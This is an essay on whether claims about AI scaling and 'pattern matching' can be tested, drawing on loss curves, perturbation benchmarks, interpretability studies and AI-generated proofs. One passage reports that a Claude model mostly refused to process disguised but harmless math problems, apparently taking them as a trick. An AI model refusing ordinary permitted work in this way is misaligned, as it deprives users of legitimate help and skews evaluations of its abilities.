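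Wei and other researchers at Google then tried the same tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. On six of the eleven, performance fell at first as the models grew, then rose. Only four still showed a steady decline. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on the betting task too. Anyone who had predicted continued decline would therefore have been wrong about most of the tasks, while a prediction of recovery at five times the computation would have failed on at least four. It is less clear that scale explains GPT-4's success, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or its training computation.

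The same kind of counterexample exists for the broader meaning of "scale". In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks, including simple counting questions with distracting details, on which reasoning models became less accurate when allowed to think for longer. These results refute the claim that more computation at answer time always helps, though it helps on many other tasks.

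Other researchers have asked whether loss predicts how well a model will do on particular tasks. Samir Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that they could predict a model's average error across a group of tasks from experiments that used twenty times less computation. Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reexamined published results in 2025 and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. The claim that scale will fix a particular mistake is about one task, and forecasts are least reliable for single tasks.

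Much better evidence arrived at the end of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses, which AI companies had rarely disclosed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures and argued that tracking progress in prediction is key to understanding advances in AI. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later.

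Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table gives some of the figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company can be compared.

| Developer | Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
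| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The ability score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Lower loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for greater ability.

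A weaker claim remains plausible, that among models given similar training after pretraining, those with lower loss are more capable. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 fit this, since neither was a reasoning model and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. But one pair is weak evidence, and over longer periods almost everything about the models changed at once. A developer could test the weaker claim properly by giving several pretrained models the same later training and comparing the results.

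None of this lets anyone predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, people who say scale will fix a specific defect know that the loss will fall, but not how far it has to fall before the defect goes away.

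### The acceleration of 2026

The curve predicts that loss falls more slowly over time. If a developer multiplies its computation by ten every year and starts with a reducible loss of 1, that loss falls by 0.109 in the first year, 0.097 in the second and 0.086 in the third. OpenAI's loss instead began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR later widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

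More computation alone is a poor explanation for a change of that size. With a fixed recipe, making the fall seven times faster means raising the yearly growth factor in computation to the seventh power. A developer that had been quadrupling its computation every year would have to start multiplying it by more than 16,000 a year. Something else must have changed, or the earlier figures must have been unusually flat.

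They do look flat. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep fall is largely catch-up and should ease once OpenAI has caught up. A continued fall at the same rate through 2027 would count against this explanation.

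Anthropic's figures also suggest an acceleration, but a smaller one. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November an internal model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.04 a year. The rate therefore roughly doubled, which is far less than OpenAI's change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. Anthropic's separate measurements make it less likely that the whole acceleration is an artefact.

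The acceleration is not evidence for "scale will fix it", though enthusiasts may see it that way, because the slogan is just as compatible with a slowdown. The curve with a fixed recipe did give a definite prediction, and the 2026 results contradicted it. If someone had predicted a steeper fall and said why, the results would have supported that explanation.

Ability scores showed no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note in which three METR researchers suggest why. They think that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores even when the loss changes little. This explanation keeps the link between loss and ability by adding an assumption, but others can test the assumption. If it is right, scores should track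 the loss more closely when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which gives the explanation some support but does not yet show a break in early 2026.

The speed-ups that do appear in ability scores came at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread, now reports that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The writer suggests that both changes may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, improvements that people attribute to scale in general came from a specific method, when each company began using it heavily.

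### When better methods count as scale

Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. This is a serious problem for anyone who used "scale will fix it" to mean that larger training runs would bring the improvements. The disclosure covers only most of the models, though, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the very largest may have used more.

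A defender can answer with "effective computation", which multiplies the computation a developer used by the efficiency of its methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast efficiency improves, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Even at the slowest of these rates, better methods alone would increase effective computation tenfold in a little over two years. So if someone promises that a defect will disappear with ten times the computation, it matters whether they mean the computation used or effective computation.

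Effective computation is a useful idea if researchers measure the gain in efficiency on one set of tasks and use it to predict results on another. It becomes an escape hatch if they infer the gain from the improvement they are trying to explain. A model that can suddenly do long division must then have had more effective computation, so the claim that ability follows effective computation is true by definition.

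Methods and computation are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new network design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Dividing credit for the larger gain between the design and the computation makes little sense, because neither would have produced it alone. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments. But if the computation behind every experiment counts as scale, almost no discovery in AI could be evidence against "scale will fix it".

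An experiment can answer the narrower question of how much a particular kind of improvement helps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and they warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also think better designs may be valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Still, an experiment like theirs can distinguish between the predictions "better data would fix this" and "a larger network would fix this".

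### Where was the wall?

Sceptics have their own slogan, "deep learning is hitting a wall", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made famous with an essay in March 2022. Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that the measures that had improved did not capture genuine comprehension. Both points were reasonable, but the essay did not name a test score that deep learning would never exceed or a date by which progress would stop. Soon afterwards, Marcus did offer a bet with named tasks and a deadline.

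Without those details, "there is a wall ahead" is an existence claim, like "some scale will fix it". Another year of rapid progress cannot refute it, just as another year of foolish mistakes cannot refute the claim about scale.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more specific version of the claim in late 2024, when he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. This version specifies where the wall is and when developers reached it. Losses published in 2026 show that it had some basis. OpenAI's had hardly changed between GPT-4 and most of the models that followed, and Claude's stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Sonnet. GPT-4.5, which was larger and had a lower loss, was an early sign that the plateau was not a limit. The 2026 results settle that question for now, as Raschka (2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures in *Pre-training is (still) not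 plateauing*, and Anthropic's figures support this conclusion. Sceptics who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled at these companies were largely right, but they were wrong if they also said that it could go no further.

The claim that abilities would stop improving did even worse. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 that August, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored almost 159 in March 2026. In Epoch AI's study, progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. Scores on the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts allowed, still rose at a steady rate. Progress could still stall in a field where answers are harder to check, but anyone who claims it has would need to name the field and show that scores there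 have stopped rising.

Some people now respond to this progress by saying that the wall applied only to pretraining, and others by saying that the successes belong to hybrid systems, which combine language models with other kinds of software. Others say that "wall" only ever meant diminishing returns. The scaling curve has implied diminishing returns since 2020, because each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the one before. If sceptics mean only that, they agree with the people who drew the curve, and their claim gives no reason to expect progress to stop.

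The supply of text is a more plausible limit on scaling. Patel and Han point out that people are not producing another internet, and that developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. If text written by AI models is a poor substitute, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall. They say they have no active reason to expect this. A sceptic who does expect it could name the year when the leading developers' losses will stop falling, and the figures the companies now publish would show whether the sceptic was right.

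## Can "it is only pattern matching" be tested?

Many sceptics doubt that scaling will fix language models' mistakes because they think the models only match patterns. By this, some mean how models are trained. Developers adjust a network until it predicts text well, so what it learns comes from statistical regularities in that text. Others claim that a model's mechanism for answering a question is to blend stored fragments rather than work out the answer. Still others predict failures, such as a model solving familiar problems but not unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty.

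No behaviour could refute "it is only pattern matching" as a description of how a model was trained, because a model that failed every test and a model that passed every test might have had the same training. Developers' records could show that the description is incomplete, since reasoning models also learn by reinforcement. A sceptic can still use the description as a motte, an easily defended substitute for a stronger claim. When asked for evidence that models match patterns, the sceptic points to how developers train them, which nobody disputes, and later concludes that a model could never diagnose an unfamiliar illness.

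### From training to inability

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Language models learn statistical patterns.
2. A system that learns statistical patterns cannot reason.
3. Therefore language models cannot reason.

The argument is valid if "statistical patterns" means the same thing throughout. In a broad sense, the rules of arithmetic are patterns in any text full of sums, and a system might learn to add by learning them. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen. They trained a small network on addition in which totals wrap round to zero after 112, as hours do on a clock. The network saw only some of the possible sums and at first memorised them, but with more training it became accurate on the sums it had not seen. The researchers examined its workings and found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities. It had learned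 a general method from examples alone, so the claim that pattern learners cannot work anything out is false in the broad sense.

"Statistical patterns" might mean only which words tend to appear together. A system that learned nothing else probably couldn't reason. But then the sceptic has to show that language models learn nothing else, and the way developers train them does not show that.

People made the same leap long before chatbots. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) recounts that critics dismissed earlier neural networks as mere statistical approximations of linguistic behaviour that could not capture what human speakers know. Noam Chomsky had argued that people produce sentences by applying unconscious rules to nested structures. Millière reviews a growing number of experiments suggesting that language models learn such nested structure from text, and considers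 it premature to dismiss the models on principle.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave sceptics a better argument by imagining a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. After each remark someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person for an hour, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he was right, good answers don't prove intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces them.

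Block's argument is about what is possible in principle. He knew that nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations, and real models face the same limit. If only ten words would make sense at each point in a conversation, a conversation of 100 words has 10^100 sensible versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A model with a trillion (10^12) parameters can store almost none of those versions, so if it responds sensibly to new conversations of that length, it must be combining smaller pieces by some method. The claim that it is "only pattern matching" then becomes a claim about how general that method is, which researchers can investigate.

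### "Mere association" in animals

Psychologists who study animals have had a similar dispute for more than a century. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to credit an animal with a higher faculty if a lower one would explain its behavior. The lower one was usually association, a learned link such as that between seeing a lever and pressing it.

This advice was most useful when someone turned it into a prediction. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner. The horse was reacting to small movements that people made without noticing. Pfungst could use this explanation to predict when Hans would fail, which he could not have done with "it is only a horse." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains in *Jagged Intelligence*,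 published in The Yale Review, that AI researchers have not generally adopted such controls, which people who study babies and animals spend years learning to design.

Precise claims about association can also turn out to be false. If a rat presses a lever purely out of habit, making it dislike the food while it is away from the lever should not change how often it presses. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food, then made the food repellent by pairing it with illness. When the rats next had access to the lever, which now delivered nothing, they pressed less, so they had evidently learned that pressing led to the food. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the food was made repellent, so the same action could be a habit in one animal and not in another.

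A defender of association could reply that the rats had also formed a link between pressing and food. That theory is reasonable, but adopting it means giving up the original claim about habit. Someone who can add any link after seeing the result can explain whatever an animal does, just as someone who can widen the meaning of "pattern" can explain whatever an AI system does.

### What training on text predicts

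McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, derived predictions from the description of training. They reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer to a given input is the one with the highest value of

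P(input | answer) × P(answer)

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Only one answer fits a given message, so P(input | answer) should be zero for all the others, and it should not matter how common a sentence is. But a network's estimates are rarely exact. If a model assigns 0.9 to the fit of the right sentence and 0.05 to the fit of a slightly wrong one that is 100 times as common, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives the wrong sentence the higher score, 5 to 0.9. GPT-4 made errors like this. In one message about people's names, it wrote "changed for security reasons" where the correct decoding was "chanted for security reasons".

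The researchers tested five models on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Case predicted to be easier | Score | Case predicted to be harder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely sentence | 53% |
| Swap "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer is a likely sentence | 83% | The answer is an unlikely sentence | 2% |
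| Translate into Pig Latin | The commonest variant | 42% | A rare variant | 23% |

The most striking result came from ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, followed by shifts of 1 and 3. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages that used these three shifts and fewer than 3% of those that used any other shift. A person who knew the general procedure could decode them all. Claude 3 also did best with a shift of 13 but decoded some rare shifts well, so it seemed to have learned something more general.

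This is good evidence because we would have no reason to expect such gaps if GPT-4 were carrying out a general procedure. But it supports a limited claim, since McCoy and colleagues say they are predicting which tasks are harder for a model, not which are impossible. They asked for answers without worked steps, and point out that anyone claiming a model cannot do a task would have to try the strongest prompting available.

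McCoy, Yao and colleagues soon repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Most of the gap between common and rare tasks vanished. For example, o1 scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at making them from the second letters. Some gaps returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also still did better when the answer was likely text. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more tokens before reaching unlikely ones.

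Anyone who had concluded from GPT-4's scores that language models could not handle rare variants was therefore proved wrong within about a year of the first results, but the claim that rare variants are harder still held. That claim is difficult to test from accuracy alone once a model gets nearly everything right, but the model may still need longer working for the rare variants. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 needed more tokens for small programs written in an unexpected form than for the same kind of program in the standard form, and was still less accurate.

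### Reworded and counterfactual problems

If a model has learned only how a type of problem looks, it should make mistakes when the appearance changes but the solution stays the same. Researchers at Apple tested this in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on 100 school arithmetic problems. Mitchell quotes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's "were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a solver that has learned to subtract whenever a problem mentions a smaller group will get 185. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), one added clause cut accuracy by up to 65% in the Apple tests, and other researchers found that reordering a problem's statements could cut it by more than 30%.

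*Measuring Stability* also describes a retest that applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models mostly handled new formatting and paraphrases, but GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the prompt contained a lot of extra material. Retests on published problems are less reliable because models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that Claude Haiku 4.5 may have seen the reworded problems in GSM-Symbolic, which was public before the model's training cutoff.

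Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or writing the problem along a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some models with published parameters lost around half. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked back and forth across a grid, but only 65% when it snaked up and down.

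Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but when Golikov and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had mostly refused to process the disguised text. They suspect that its safety training led it to treat the text as an attempt to trick it. A sceptic who looked only at the scores would have counted these refusals as failures of reasoning, and might have taken the drop as strong evidence of pattern matching. GPT-5.4's success also calls for some caution, because it could have recognised published problems under their disguise and recalled the answers.

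A counterfactual test gives a model a problem whose premises contradict what it has learned, such as a question that depends on a table listing Lyon as the capital of France. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini was as accurate with false tables as with true ones when it only had to look up one cell. When it had to combine several facts, its accuracy was 10 points lower with false tables, and 19 points lower on the hardest questions. Stronger models did better but still showed a gap. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two small models fell from 75% to 41% and from 64% to 36% when premises contradicted what they had memorised.

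These results support the prediction that familiar facts interfere with reasoning, especially over several steps. But the models often did reason from unfamiliar premises, so the results don't support the prediction that they cannot. Difficulty is also easy to mistake for unfamiliarity. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that o4-mini was nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a change, but got fewer than half right when it first had to infer a hidden value from the program's earlier output. The second kind of question has an extra step, so the lower score may be unrelated to patterns in the training data.

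### Leaked answers and rare languages

A model that has seen a test's answers may not need to reason. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions or using questions published after the model's training data ended. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021 and much worse on later ones. On new questions resembling an older arithmetic test, some models scored up to 8% lower than on the original.

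It is harder to rule out that a model has seen many similar problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) addresses this by testing models in programming languages that hardly anyone uses, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like the dialogue of a play. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Python projects outnumber those in the rare languages by between 340 and more than 60,000 to one. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In the rare languages, the best score was about 11%, even when models could see the results of running their code and try again up to five times.

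Someone who thinks models rely on familiar code would expect this gap. But the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and a skilled programmer who had just read the manual would struggle too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the awkwardness adds to the difficulty.

They and a colleague then gave coding agents more freedom, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). An agent could work through the problems in one long session, run code and keep files. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that, across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code in the rare language, then corrected those programs. When the researchers forbade this, scores fell by up to 63 percentage points.

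The agents relied on Python, which they knew well, but a person who writes a translator to avoid a tedious language is solving the problem intelligently, and nobody had given the agents the translator. The tools alone do not explain the result. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* reports that more output and more runs of the code helped strong agents but did little for weak ones. The prediction that models cannot program in languages with very little training data is false for the best agents with tools, but in early 2026 it was still nearly right for models writing the code directly with only a few attempts.

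### If people match patterns too

The word "only" implies that people have something the models lack. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people do better than models at everyday reasoning about causes. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The correct completion is that the soup gets colder, but both people and models tended to choose "warmer".

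People chose correctly 71% of the time on average, but their accuracy depended heavily on details that should not have mattered. When coffee was on the table, 79% saw that it would get colder, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best fitted people's, tended to do badly on the same categories of question (the correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match). People in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention does not explain the human errors.

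The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to the abstract relations that mattered, such as whether a painting was north or south of Ali. Others responded to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's when the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads. Switching off the heads that tracked abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning.

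The evidence about people is indirect, since nobody disabled parts of their brains. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human mistakes without sharing the mechanism that causes them. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), also resembled people less, and the study does not establish how they avoided the human errors.

Still, the study makes "only" difficult to defend. If errors caused by irrelevant wording prove that a system doesn't reason, then most people don't reason when they answer questions about soup. A sceptic who calls the human errors lapses in performance that leave competence intact needs a reason not to say the same of the models. A more promising reply is that people can step back and notice their mistakes, which Studdiford and Lupyan accept. "Only pattern matching" would then mean pattern matching without the ability to check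 and correct the result. Researchers can test that by measuring how often a model finds its own errors without being told there are any.

### What evidence from inside a network could show

Researchers can test the claim about mechanism on a particular task by changing parts of the network. If the model stores each answer separately, damaging a small part of the network should spoil some answers and leave others intact. If it uses one general procedure, the damage should affect all the answers in similar ways. If that procedure has intermediate steps, changing an intermediate result should change the final answer to match.

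Anthropic researchers did an experiment of the last kind in 2025. They asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A model that had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this. They also examined how the model added two-digit numbers. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out its last digit using something like a memorised table of single-digit sums, so the model was neither purely recalling answers nor using the method children learn at school.

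Studdiford and Lupyan found a similar mix among Gemma's heads, some of which tracked abstract relations. Results like these contradict the claim that language models contain only links between particular words. But they cannot show that a model reasons in general, because each experiment covers a few tasks and a model may use a general method for one task and a shortcut for another.

### New mathematics

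The boldest prediction sceptics draw from the pattern-matching claim is that language models can rearrange what people have written but cannot produce new mathematics. This is a good prediction to test because one clear counterexample would refute it. The solution to an unsolved problem cannot be in the training data, and a computer can check each step of a proof, so a fluent but mistaken argument will not pass.

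The prediction that language models cannot produce new mathematics is false. The first counterexamples were modest. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote programs and a computer scored them, found a larger set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line than mathematicians had known. A later system, AlphaEvolve, improved on several other known results in 2025. Much stronger counterexamples came in late 2026. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) recounts that on 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous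 in mathematics. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer.

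One reply is that the models recombined existing ideas. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that the proof rests on earlier human work and that OpenAI did not credit that work properly. This is a serious complaint about credit. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and if recombining ideas can settle problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, the label "recombination" gives no reason to expect a limit. A sceptic could make a testable prediction again by naming something that recombination will not achieve by a given date, such as founding a branch of mathematics that other mathematicians take up.

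Another reply is that the checking program deserves the credit because it rejected bad attempts. A checker can reject a wrong step, but something still has to propose the right one. A proof with 1,000 steps and two options at each has about 10^301 possible versions, so blind guessing would never find it. The sceptic may still predict that a model without a checker will make more mistakes, but that is a separate claim about a different system, and it is easy to test.

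These results do not refute everything sceptics have said. Mitchell quotes a 2022 essay in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Leading models now also learn by reinforcement, and many learn from images, so their successes do not contradict this claim, and it cannot be used to predict what they will be unable to do.

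The claims that rare tasks are harder than common ones and that familiar facts interfere with reasoning also survive, because they still have evidence behind them and don't imply that a model cannot prove theorems. The description of training and the claim that models lack a kind of understanding that doesn't affect what they do survive because neither ever ruled out any behaviour. Neither helps a doctor decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, but the finding that models favour likely answers is a reason to check more carefully when a patient may have a rare disease.

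## When is changing the standard for intelligence legitimate?

People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. Sceptics who thought only an intelligent being could do the task have usually asked for something harder instead of accepting that the machine is intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck on the "chorus of critics" who said "that's not thinking" whenever someone got a computer to do something new. Enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts, but some of the old tests were poor and worth replacing.

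### What people said before and after

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game in 1996 and in a match in 1997. After the 1996 games, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it did not. He said a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that he has also argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" in this way to preserve humanity's distinction.

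In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In March 2025 researchers found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but hardly anyone concluded that machine intelligence had arrived. Some critics had rejected the test years earlier, so they did not have to change their minds when a model passed. Chollet called it a red herring in 2019 because it leaves the decision to judges who have no clear definition of intelligence, and in 2024 he told Communications of the ACM that it was about deceiving people.

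*Hunting undead stochastic parrots* gives an example that is less favourable to sceptics. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, could add two-digit numbers. Bender and Koller's prediction was good in that it ruled something out. Anyone who still holds the view behind it needs to explain why that view no longer implies that models cannot add.

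### The charge of dogma

In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accused some sceptics of dogma. They were answering the objection that language models only parrot their training data. They argued that people who raise this objection are no longer defending a scientific hypothesis if they retreat each time a model succeeds and always predict failure just beyond its latest achievement.

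The four researchers argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way. In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation |
| Expert | Win gold at academic olympiads, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters |
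| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

Chen and colleagues concluded that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third, superhuman tier because few people reach it. The proofs about Yang–Mills theory and four-dimensional spheres are at least candidates for that tier. Chen and colleagues described it months before the proofs appeared, so they could not have designed it around them.

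In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded a reply that Nature had published as *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as versatile as a person. They argue that high test scores don't show versatility, since developers can train models for the tests. They also say that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work. Models could overcome these weaknesses, so a machine could meet this standard. The reply also played down models' solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems may have stayed open because they were obscure. That was a fair point in early 2026, but it does not apply to Yang–Mills theory, which specialists had studied for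 decades.

In his letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, and he thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. He would require evidence of AGI to include behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. No machine could meet this standard, since whatever a machine does follows from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

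In a discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin made a better argument for looking at mechanisms. He said we can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but should look harder if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. When another reader asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him, he said no and cited a look-up table like Ned Block's. His position is testable if he specifies how similar a machine would have to be to a person. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes three levels at which a machine could be human-like: the problem it solves, the steps it takes and the physical parts that carry them out. Researchers can already study the steps. At Anthropic, for example, they replaced a Claude model's internal representation of Texas with one of California.

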